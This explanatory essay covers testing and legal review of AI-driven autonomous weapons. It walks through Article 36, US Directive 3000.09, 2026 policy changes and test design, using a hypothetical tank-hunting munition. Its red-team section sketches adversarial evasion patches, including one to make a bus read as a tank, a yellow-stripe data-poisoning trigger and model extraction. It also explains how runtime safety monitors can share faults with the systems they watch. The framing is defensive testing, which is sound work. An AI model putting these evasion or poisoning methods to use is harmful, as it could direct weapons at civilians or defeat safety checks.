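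The ICRC's distinction between people and objects fits the dignity argument poorly. The example munition would kill a tank's crew by the same process of sensing and matching, yet the ICRC's proposed ban covers only weapons whose target profile represents people. The distinction makes better sense as a rule about error, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded in seconds, while a tank will still be a tank half an hour after launch. The ICRC cites both dignity and error, and the two reasons lead to different conclusions about testing. Trials could in principle show how often a weapon fires on people who are surrendering, but they have no bearing on whether a machine may select a person at all. Anyone who holds that it may not would have to explain why tank crews are an exception.

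## When do law and policy require testing?

Most governments have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires them to determine, whenever they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article does not mention tests, but a state cannot determine this for a weapon that uses AI without knowing how the weapon behaves. American policy explicitly requires tests, and for some autonomous weapons it also requires senior officials to check those tests.

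### Legal reviews under Article 36

States meet this duty through a legal review. Before adopting or modifying a weapon, a state checks that its forces can use it lawfully. The reviewers, usually military lawyers, look for a treaty that bans the weapon outright, such as the one on blinding lasers. They then apply general rules, chiefly the bans on weapons that cause needless suffering or are indiscriminate by nature. They judge the weapon in its normal, expected use, so they do not have to consider every possible misuse.

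A lawyer can judge most rifles from the design and the ammunition. To judge the example munition, the lawyer has to know whether users can direct it at armoured vehicles, which depends on error rates that only trials can measure. An average error rate is not enough, because the rate can vary widely between places. On the developers' test pictures, about one flagged vehicle in a hundred was a mistake, but over the farming district about a third would be. A lawyer who saw only the first figure might approve the munition for both desert and farmland. With trial results from each, the lawyer could approve it for the desert and refuse it for farmland, because Article 36 covers weapons that are unlawful only in some circumstances.

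When lawyers review a munition that is still a set of drawings, they have no test results to study, so their review can only be provisional.

Article 36 leaves the review entirely to the state that wants the weapon. It does not set an acceptable error rate, prescribe a procedure or require the state to publish its conclusion. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but researchers have identified only about twenty that review weapons systematically. Others may do so without announcing it. The United States never joined, but it has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s under its own policy.

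#### Does a software update need a new review?

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but doesn't define when a modified weapon counts as new. Lawyers commonly include modifications that alter what a weapon does. The Red Cross would require a fresh review after any change that affects how a weapon selects targets, and American policy requires legal reviews of modifications as well as purchases. A new battery would hardly matter under either rule, but a retrained model is harder to classify because a lawyer may consider the change significant even if an engineer considers it minor.

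Suppose the developers retrain the example munition to recognise tanks under nets, and it now flags 3 per cent of civilian vehicles instead of 1 per cent. Over the farming district, it would flag an average of 15 civilian vehicles alongside 9.5 armoured ones, so about 60 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Even over the desert, the share of wrong flags would rise from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. The facts behind the lawyer's approval no longer hold, even though the retraining changed only the weights and none of the code.

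Regression test results are a better basis than the size of a change for deciding whether a modified weapon needs a review. A weapon that learned during use would be even harder to review, because it would have no finished version. Reviewers would have to either approve the learning process along with firm limits on it, or insist that the weapon stop learning before it enters service.

#### British and Australian practice

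In Britain, armed services lawyers carry out Article 36 reviews at the defence ministry's doctrine centre and advise at several points during procurement. The ministry has published an outline of how the reviews work but not the individual reviews. Its main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (version 1.1, November 2024), which covers AI across the armed forces, including in weapons. According to The Cove, a professional education site of the Australian Army, the policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", while the ministry's wider doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context.

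Australia described its review process to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018. In 2019 it presented a "system of control", in which legal review, testing, training and rules of engagement each restrict how forces use a weapon, so no single safeguard has to be perfect. The Cove calls Australia's position in the talks "permissive in form". Australia did not join the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

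Whether good test results are enough for a state to accept a weapon may depend on the wording of its requirement. A state that asks for "appropriate oversight" could accept the example munition if it performed well enough over the desert, while one that asks for "meaningful control" might reject it even then, because nobody can intervene after launch. However, neither phrase has an agreed definition.

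Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation that helped found Stop Killer Robots, lists China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Turkey among the states investing heavily in autonomous weapons. Outsiders know little about how most of these states test or review such weapons.

### US Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests of every weapon within its scope, however the weapon is procured. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or unarmed vehicles. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from top officials, known as senior review.

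#### The two senior reviews

Three officials must review and approve a weapon before formal development, which begins after its preliminary design, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

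| What reviewers verify | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design and planned use allow "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, training and doctrine allow it |
| Tests | Plans exist for realistic tests, to a standard that reflects the harm an unintended engagement could do | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that developers can reprogram the system quickly |
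| Safety | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Time and area | The weapon stays within intended limits, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

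For the example munition, the earlier review would examine a plan to fly it over desert and farmland against decoys and jamming, and the later review would examine the results. Oddly, the risk to non-targets is a separate item only in the earlier review, when officials have no trial results. They could still consider it later, as part of performance or the legal review, but the list doesn't require them to consider it separately.

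The list also sets no pass mark. Tests must "assess" the weapon's reliability, and three people then decide whether it is good enough. But the directive puts the under secretary for research in charge of work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, expected this clause to help determine how safe a weapon has to be. The department does not seem to have published any such thresholds.

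#### Weapons exempt from senior review

A weapon does not need senior review if it is semi-autonomous and has no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously. The other exemptions cover three groups of autonomous weapons:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels
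- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

In all three groups, the targets must be equipment, not people. The close-in weapon system on a crewed warship fits the first group. The example munition fits none of them, and adding a recall link would not change that, because the munition searches for tanks and does not defend anything. The exemptions apply only to senior review, so all these weapons still have to go through the ordinary tests and a legal review.

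Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, points out that the 2023 version widened the exemptions. To be exempt, supervised weapons used to need people on site who could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. Now the supervisors may be elsewhere on a network. The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles also doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massed. A supervised gun on an uncrewed boat might therefore fire on an approaching vessel without any senior official having reviewed the gun. That vessel could have a crew even though it counts as equipment.

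The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intent, which is harder to check than hardware. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy; only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A military service can field such a weapon without senior review if it intends an operator to approve each target. A commander who later wanted the weapon to select targets without an operator's approval would first need permission from senior officials.

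To keep weapons from going unexamined, the directive says procurement rules must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box that someone has to tick, because the 2012 rules didn't require anyone to ask during procurement whether a weapon was exempt. A working group that includes members from the policy, legal and testing offices advises the services when they are unsure.

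#### Changes that require fresh approval

An approved weapon needs both senior reviews again if a modified version differs "substantially" in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The difference must be large enough to put the weapon outside what the officials approved. Scharre calls this addition "particularly consequential".

If officials had approved the example munition for desert use, a version for farmland or one that also attacked artillery would probably need new approval. The clause on countermeasures reflects the risk that an enemy will make old test results obsolete, for instance by learning to build good plywood decoys. But the clause applies to modified versions, so it is less clear whether an unmodified munition would lose its approval when the decoys appeared. Other parts of the directive cover monitoring and retesting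 after fielding.

Whether an update needs review by senior officials depends largely on how officials interpret "substantially". The retrained model that flags three times as many civilian vehicles has the same structure as before, and its developers could describe it as an improved version of the same algorithm. Officials would need to see the regression tests to learn how its behavior had changed. Since legal reviews cover any intended modification, some updates may go to a lawyer but not to senior officials.

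#### The waiver

"In cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the two reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgent need or say when a waiver expires. A waiver does not remove the duties to test the weapon and to review its legality, which are in other sections. An army with a waiver for the example munition would therefore still have to test it. However, the three officials would no longer have to confirm that the tests took place or look at the results, even though an army in a hurry has good reason to cut tests short.

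### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 version required tests and training to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated. In 2023 the department changed this to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. Human Rights Watch also considers it weaker, and reports that the phrase occurs six times in the new text and never in the old one. It objects that the new sentence seems to assume its conclusion, that the measures "will" provide the confidence if a service carries them out.

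The change is reasonable because no finite number of trials can ensure that the example munition will never attack a bus. Testers can report a level of confidence, but they could not deliver the guarantee that the old wording required. The department also kept the old word in the section on testing, which still begins by stating that its purpose is to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The absence of a number probably matters more than the choice of verb. Without one, "sufficient" could mean 90 per cent confidence that fewer than one launch in fifty goes wrong, or only that three officials were satisfied.

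### Has any weapon gone through senior review?

In 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Human Rights Watch quotes this statement and a congressional report, which offered the explanation that the United States was not known to be developing weapons that would need such a review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official replied that the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the directive but could not comment on individual systems. The department was still declining to discuss particular reviews that October, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

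The 2019 statement has two plausible explanations. The services may have had no interest in weapons outside the exemptions, or they may have designed their programmes to stay within those exemptions and avoid the extra scrutiny. In the second case, the directive restrained them, though not through its tests. Public evidence does not show which explanation is right, and it includes no example of a weapon that senior officials rejected.

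The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lists three laws in which Congress has since asked for more information. One requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. Another requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The most recent requires notice of any waiver. Legislators can therefore find out whether the department uses the waiver routinely, but the public does not receive this information directly.

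### The case for and against the directive

Supporters can point to several ways the 2023 version is stricter. The old version limited how long an engagement could last, and the new one adds limits on its geographic area. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". He also welcomes the clause on training and certifying testers, since the required tests need people who know how to do them.

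The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has remained in use since 2012 and is deliberately vague. A 2018 American government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argues that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. A ship's crew facing a missile has seconds to respond, while the commander who launches the example munition may have an hour to prepare. One rule for both would probably be too lax for the munition or unworkable for the ship. This is a fair argument for flexibility, but testers need a requirement they can test. Somebody would have to define "appropriate" for each weapon, for example by setting a minimum time for reviewing the search area.

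Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not say what level is appropriate or who decides. It also criticises the waiver and the secrecy of the reviews, and notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. Its main complaint is that the directive does not prohibit any weapon. Even an autonomous weapon that targets people can go ahead if three officials approve it, or if the deputy secretary waives their review. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on such weapons, and on any that work without meaningful human control.

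Another objection is to the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 version covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the current one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the department may now disregard cases in which a weapon hits its intended target but harms civilians indirectly. An official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The worry seems overstated, because the current definition explicitly includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. If the example munition hit a tank and the blast destroyed a crowded bus beside it, that could still count as an unintended engagement.

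The objection about bans is harder to answer under the directive, because the directive is a procedure for approving weapons. Better tests would give officials better grounds for refusing a weapon, but would not require them to refuse it.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews of the text. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one.

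Updating the directive need not weaken its rules. Officials said in 2023 that policy would have to change as AI matured (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). According to Just Security, the directive needs clearer definitions but no overhaul. CSIS notes that it is now on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The previous process was far slower. Human Rights Watch reports that departmental directives may stay in force for up to ten years, and that the department reissued this one in 2017 without substantive change.

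The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, and it plans a test range for such systems if Congress funds it. Contracts or other means must prevent suppliers from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The stated purpose of this rule is to protect soldiers who depend on the system, but the rule should also help testers, since an unannounced update could invalidate their results.

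The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. Senior review is already internal, so the quality of internal checks matters a great deal.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the signing. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an incident, so that an ally withdrew American access to its bases. Gallego wrote before the new version existed, so his letter is no evidence that the Pentagon intended to weaken the safeguards. But losing access to bases is a risk of poor testing that matters even to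 people who care only about military advantage.

### The Senate committee's provisions

A directive is easy to change because the department that must obey it also writes it. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of the directive into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill would codify the existing review process and add criteria for verification, validation, testing and evaluation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds, would be responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as anticipated against enemies who adapt.

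The draft is also more specific about what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. However well it had done in trials, the example munition could not meet these conditions as designed, because nobody can communicate with it after launch. Its makers would have to add a data link, which an enemy could jam. The current directive is less demanding, because it allows a weapon that cannot keep within the intended limits to end the engagement by itself.

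Another provision would create a central repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could improve tests considerably. If one unit reported that its munition had followed a tractor for two seconds before breaking off, testers elsewhere could add similar tractors to their trials before anyone was hurt. The repository would depend on units reporting their own mistakes, which they may be reluctant to do.

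In its draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies and forbids only a few uses, such as letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a Democratic bill, so the idea of statutory testing rules has support from both parties, at least within the committee. The House Armed Services Committee has also drafted a section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. A later draft of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026, and Congress had not enacted the bill by then.

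### The UN talks on conventional weapons

The main international forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states restricted landmines in 1980 and banned blinding lasers in 1995. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They began meeting in 2014 and have met as a formal group of governmental experts since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

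In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One restates the duty to review new weapons, and another makes risk assessment and mitigation part of designing, testing and deploying them. The principles are not binding and do not specify what a test must show. Later draft treaty language would require realistic tests, whereas Article 36 in theory lets a state approve a weapon based on simulations and the manufacturer's claims alone.

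The United States has opposed negotiating new international law on these weapons and argued for voluntary commitments instead. In 2021 it proposed a code of conduct, which won little support in the UN talks, according to Human Rights Watch. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on military AI outside the UN, which calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. The Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states by November 2024. The declaration gives nobody the power to check whether these states carry out the testing.

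The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* (2023) set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty. States missed that target, but in November 2026 they decided in Geneva to start developing international rules.

A duty to test may be one of the easier parts to negotiate, because the United States already imposes one on itself and the Red Cross supports including one in a treaty. States would find it harder to agree on a minimum standard of performance, or on letting outsiders see the results.

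## How is a test regime designed?

Law and policy require tests of weapons like the example munition, but they leave most of the design to the people who run the tests. The Pentagon has published two documents on test design, neither of which sets a pass mark. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures. It comes from the operational test office, which oversees operational tests independently of the programmes that build weapons. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers advice, mainly to government teams that test systems during development.

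The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, as they did for the example munition. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature.

### Defining the operating envelope

Testers first need to know where, when and against what the army intends to use the munition. A first draft of its operating envelope might limit it to desert, in daylight, with visibility above 5 kilometres, wind below 40 kilometres an hour and no more than 20 civilian vehicles in the rectangle. A crew should be able to check each limit before launch, because a limit on civilian vehicles, for example, is useless if nobody can count them.

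Even a narrow envelope contains too many situations to test them all. The guidebook lists factors such as cloud, sun angle, vegetation, snow, wildlife, bystanders and enemy action, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily face "billions to trillions" of combinations. Fifteen factors with four settings each give 4¹⁵ combinations, or about a billion, and five more such factors bring the total to about a trillion. Testing a billion combinations at one flight an hour would take more than 100,000 years. Testers therefore have to choose a small sample, and much of the design work is choosing it well.

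### Writing requirements that testers can check

Requirements for how an autonomous system should behave are often too vague to test, or contradict one another. The guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that must not touch objects but must grasp a tool, which is an object. Similarly, if the example munition must attack armoured vehicles but must not attack medical vehicles, engineers do not know whether it should attack an armoured ambulance. A human crew would probably work out what the requirements meant, but the munition will do whatever it learned from its developers' labels.

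The guidebook recommends that requirements define the decisions a system must make, the knowledge it needs, the standard for a good decision and the conditions in which the standard applies. For the munition, one requirement might cover:

- the decision: whether to attack an object that it is tracking
- the knowledge: the object's class and position, and whether the position is trustworthy
- the standard: flag at least 90 per cent of armoured fighting vehicles and at most 1 in 1,000 other vehicles, counting ambulances as other vehicles
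- the conditions: everywhere inside the desert envelope.

The figures are invented, but testers could check them. The present model would fail, because it flags 10 civilian vehicles in 1,000.

The guidebook also calls for involving testers while officials are still writing the requirements, partly because testers need information from inside the system. If nobody requires the munition to record its scores and send them back, testers will know only where it came down. They won't be able to tell whether the camera, the model or the navigation system caused it to miss a tank.

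### Keeping the data apart

The manual divides a model's data into four sets. "Validation" here means tuning the model, rather than checking that the weapon does what its users need.

| Set | Purpose | Do developers see it? | For the example munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusts the weights | Yes | 200,000 pictures from army exercises |
| Validation | Helps developers choose settings, such as when to stop training | Yes | 20,000 more pictures from the same exercises |
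| Test | Measures the finished model | Yes | The 1,000 pictures behind the 95 and 1 per cent figures |
| Independent test | Measures performance in conditions like those of real operations | No | Pictures from another desert and season, with unfamiliar vehicles and some faulty images |

Developers must not see the independent set because even honest developers will fit their model to any test they can repeat. Suppose they train 20 versions of the model, each of which finds 95 per cent of tanks in the long run. They try every version on the same 100 pictures of tanks and keep the best. If the versions make their mistakes independently, there is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one will find 98 tanks or more. The developers would then report at least 98 per cent, though the version they kept is no better than the others and would find about 95 per cent of the tanks in a fresh set of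 pictures.

The manual requires that the independent set have "no common instance" with the others. Testers should read this strictly, because two frames taken a second apart in the same video show the same tank on the same ground. A model that has memorised the first will do well on the second. Splitting the data by place and date avoids this.

The independent set also becomes less reliable each time testers explain a failure in detail, because developers learn something about its contents. Testers can slow this down by reporting only scores for broad groups, such as "lorries in dust", and by adding new pictures. The manual provides for the set to grow over time and requires each programme to appoint a trusted agent to help develop and maintain the test data.

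Keeping the pictures secret does not make them realistic, however. The guidebook points out that adversaries conceal their equipment and tactics, so there is no data on how they will behave in a future war. Another data problem it lists is that some manufacturers call key data proprietary and refuse to share it. To prevent that, the manual tells test organisations to help write contracts that give them access to the training data and the model.

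### Precision and recall

The manual requires test strategies to include a model's accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct. The other two are

precision = tanks flagged / everything flagged

recall = tanks flagged / all tanks present

Suppose the munition's model searches a busy district with 10 tanks and 990 civilian vehicles. As before, it finds 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. The average results would be:

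| | Flagged as tanks | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 9.9 | 980.1 | 990 |

Recall is 9.5 / 10, or 95 per cent. Precision is 9.5 / 19.4, or 49 per cent, so about half of the model's detections are civilian vehicles. Civilian vehicles are so common that the 1 per cent the model mistakes for tanks outnumber the 95 per cent of tanks it correctly detects.

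This problem does not show up in the model's overall accuracy. The model judges 989.6 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, or 98.96 per cent. A model that never flagged anything would be useless, but it would score slightly higher, at 99 per cent, because it would judge all 990 civilian vehicles correctly.

As in the farming district, precision depends on the mix of vehicles as well as the model. Precision was 99 per cent on the developers' pictures, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure to an army that would get 49 per cent. Testers should therefore calculate precision for the traffic they expect inside the envelope, and state what traffic they assumed.

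Raising the threshold for attack usually improves precision at the cost of recall. If a threshold of 0.97 cut recall to 80 per cent and false alarms to 0.2 per cent, the model would flag 8 tanks and about 2 civilian vehicles, for a precision of 80 per cent. Whether that is better depends on how bad it is to miss a tank compared with hitting a bus. The guidebook also suggests the F1-score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

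F1 = 2 × tanks flagged / (2 × tanks flagged + civilian vehicles flagged + tanks missed)

The score rises from 0.65 to 0.80 with the higher threshold. But it is a poor choice for setting the munition's threshold because its formula counts missing a tank and wrongly flagging a bus as equally bad, which few people would accept for a weapon.

### From the model to the live weapon

The guidebook recommends testing single components first and working up to the whole system, because methods that cover many situations simplify those situations, while realistic tests are too slow and expensive to cover many.

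Testers begin with the model alone, running it on the independent pictures and breaking down the results by vehicle, distance, light and weather. Training involves chance, so repeating it on the same pictures can produce a different model, and the manual requires testers to take this into account. The test results therefore apply only to the weights that were tested. If a manufacturer repeats the training, the new model needs its own tests, even if nothing else has changed.

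Next they test the model inside the weapon. Engineers may have to compress the model to fit the munition's small processor, for example by rounding its weights, and a bus that scored 0.88 on the developers' computer may then score 0.91. Testers can also connect the munition's computer to a simulated camera and check that it scores pictures fast enough. If it took two seconds per picture, it would produce only one or two scores during the three seconds of tracking before an attack. Testers can also check whether a false satellite position would lead the munition outside its rectangle.

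Testers then simulate whole missions, perhaps thousands in a night. They can use these simulations to search for boundaries where a small change in conditions causes a large change in behaviour. For example, the model's scores for tanks might hold steady up to a height of 600 metres and drop sharply by 700. Testers would then concentrate their live flights between those heights, since a flight whose outcome they already know provides little evidence. If the live results disagree with the simulation, they correct the simulation and repeat the earlier runs.

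Live tests can include simulated parts. In one arrangement, a real munition with an inert warhead flies over empty desert while a computer feeds it images of an imaginary convoy passing a school. A real operator sits at a simulated control station, and software controls the enemy's vehicles. Nobody is at risk if the munition targets a simulated school bus.

Testers can also put the munition's camera and software into another aircraft, called a surrogate. A reusable drone can fly the same approach fifty times, whereas a munition is lost once it dives. The guidebook describes testing software in simulated aircraft, then in small drones, then in a modified fighter, before it enters its intended aircraft. A surrogate may vibrate less or turn faster than the munition, so the last flights have to use the munition itself. Developmental tests usually come before the operational test.

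#### Looking for hazards before the first flight

Live tests of an unproven system can themselves be dangerous. The guidebook recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which experts take each command in a system and ask how it could cause harm. For an "abort" command on the munition, they would consider four possibilities:

- Nobody gives the command, or the software fails to give it when the 30 minutes run out.
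- The software gives it over a village, and the munition crashes into a house.
- It comes too late, after the dive has begun.
- It stops too soon, and the munition starts searching again.

The guidebook summarises a case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft that a neural network would fly. Experts applied this analysis after the aircraft's mandatory safety checks but before its flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. For instance, it was sometimes unclear how control should pass between the human and the software. This suggests that the usual checks miss a good deal, but the count depends on what the team considered an issue, and nobody knows how many of the issues would have led to an accident.

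### Combinatorial, differential and fuzz testing

The manual names three techniques from software engineering that help testers find faults with fewer trials.

*Combinatorial testing* systematically covers the ways conditions can interact. Five factors with four settings each have 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings. If low sun and dust together make a tarpaulin look like a turret, one of the 16 will contain both. These trials could still miss a fault that requires three particular settings at once, so testers may need to cover every set of three, which takes more trials.

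In *differential testing*, testers give the same input to similar programs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. They could run the old and retrained models on a million unlabelled pictures and examine only the pictures on which the two disagree. This saves a great deal of labelling, but it misses any mistake that both models make.

*Fuzz testing* feeds a system random or unexpected inputs. For the munition, these might be half a camera frame, a rectangle of negative width or a clock that jumps back an hour. Fuzz testing is good at finding crashes and poor error handling, but it shows little about whether the model confuses tractors with tanks, since random inputs rarely look like either.

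### Adding an enemy

Live fire tests examine how well a weapon survives attack and how much damage it does. The manual requires these tests to include four kinds of attack on AI: evasion, data poisoning, interrogation and extraction.

To test evasion, a red team could look for a painted panel that stops the munition from recognizing a tank. A program starts with a picture of a tank that scores 0.97, slightly alters the panel in the picture, keeps any change that lowers the score, and repeats this thousands of times. Because a pattern that works on a screen may fail in sunlight, the team then paints the best panel, fixes it to a real tank, and flies the munition's camera past it at different heights and times of day. The team should also look for a pattern that makes a bus score above 0.90, since an enemy might want the munition to kill civilians to discredit the army that launched it.

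To test for data poisoning, the team might take a copy of the training set and add 500 pictures of tanks with a yellow stripe, all labelled "other". Developers then retrain the model without knowing about the change. The test shows whether their checks catch the false labels and, if not, whether the retrained model fails to recognise tanks with a yellow stripe.

Interrogation means probing a system to learn how it responds, and extraction means getting information out of it. The example munition is especially vulnerable to both because it crashes with its warhead unarmed when it finds no target. That protects bystanders, but it may leave an enemy with a working camera, processor and model. Testers should give the red team a complete munition and see what decoys the team can design in a month.

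The guidebook acknowledges that assumptions about adversaries may not match real threats, and recommends repeating the tests as understanding of the system improves.

### Testing the operators

The manual requires testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system leaves its expected limits. Testers must also assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. An operator who likes the munition may still misunderstand it, and the guidebook warns against relying on questionnaires about users' opinions.

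Testers can measure how well operators predict what a weapon will do. They might give 20 operators the map, weather and traffic for 40 missions and ask whether the munition would attack a tank, attack something else or find nothing in each. They would then run the missions in simulation and compare the results with the predictions. If the munition attacked the wrong targets in a farming district and the operators hadn't expected it to, they would need better training, or the army would need to set tighter limits on the conditions in which the munition is used.

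The munition as designed cannot be stopped, so suppose engineers add a data link with video and a recall button. The munition tracks its target for three seconds and then dives for six. If the video arrives a second late and the recall command takes another second, the operator has seven seconds to notice a mistake and respond. Testers should let operators watch two hours of correct behaviour before showing them the munition locking on to a bus. A shorter test would leave no time for automation complacency to set in, so it would make the recall button look more useful than it is.

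### Runtime assurance

Testing cannot cover every situation, so engineers may add runtime assurance, a simpler, separately checked program that takes over during the mission when the AI is about to leave safe limits. The program can be simpler than the AI because checking whether an action is safe can be much easier than choosing a good one. Many times a second, it reads the weapon's position, speed and condition and checks the AI's next command against the limits. It then lets the command through, alters it, or switches to a fixed routine such as circling or crashing unarmed.

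One way to write such a limit uses a control barrier function, a quantity that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe. For the example munition, let h be its distance in metres from the edge of the approved rectangle. The program enforces the rule

dh/dt ≥ −0.1 × h

where dh/dt is how fast the distance is changing, in metres per second. In words, the munition may approach the edge at no more than a tenth of its remaining distance per second. If it flies straight at the edge at 30 metres per second, it must start to turn when it is 300 metres away. At 150 metres it may approach at only 15 metres per second, and at the edge it may not approach at all. It therefore never crosses, provided that it can turn quickly enough and knows where it is.

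Researchers have tested this approach for the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out flight software. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to hold a steady course, flew an aircraft towards another. The safety program altered the network's commands to make the aircraft take evasive action. Altering commands can preserve more performance than handing control to a cautious backup.

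The real aircraft flew with a program of this kind in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the program succeeded at all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately pushed against the limits. A human flew each time, so the tests show that the program can restrain a pilot, but AI software might approach the limits in ways that no pilot tried.

For weapons, the main weakness of runtime assurance is that it can enforce only limits that a simple program can check. Such a program can check distance, height and time, but it can't reliably tell a tank from a bus, because a program that could would be as complicated as the model it was supposed to monitor. The safeguard can also share a fault with the system it monitors. If jamming shifts the munition's estimated position by 600 metres, a boundary check that uses the same estimate will also be wrong by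 600 metres. An independent sensor would help. For example, a sensor that measures the munition's own movements could provide a second position estimate, and the safeguard could trigger an unarmed crash if the two estimates differed by more than 100 metres.

The guidebook acknowledges that safe boundaries are hard to define, and that the extra program adds complexity and needs its own tests. It still allows weaker evidence about the AI when a validated safeguard is on board. That is reasonable for the risk of flying out of the rectangle, but the safeguard does nothing to reduce the risk of attacking a bus inside it, so accepting weaker evidence about that risk would be a mistake.

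### Changing and retesting AI software on the X-62A

The X-62A also shows how quickly a team can change AI software and test it again. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), published by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, describes the first flights in early December 2022. The Air Combat Evolution programme had run in simulation for less than three years before developers loaded their software into the aircraft and made several flights over several days.

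The programme had completed 21 test flights by September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The flights led to the first dogfights between an AI-controlled fighter and a human pilot.

The X-62A team trained the software in simulation, flew it, compared its behaviour with the simulator's predictions, changed it and flew it again. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that a new version could fly within hours without airworthiness or safety problems. They credited the aircraft's safety trip system, which disconnects the AI at set limits. The guidebook normally recommends thorough tests after any change to safety-critical code and lighter tests after other changes. The team could move faster because a mistake in the new code was less likely to destroy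 the aircraft. Testers of the example munition could copy this method by flying its software in a piloted surrogate.

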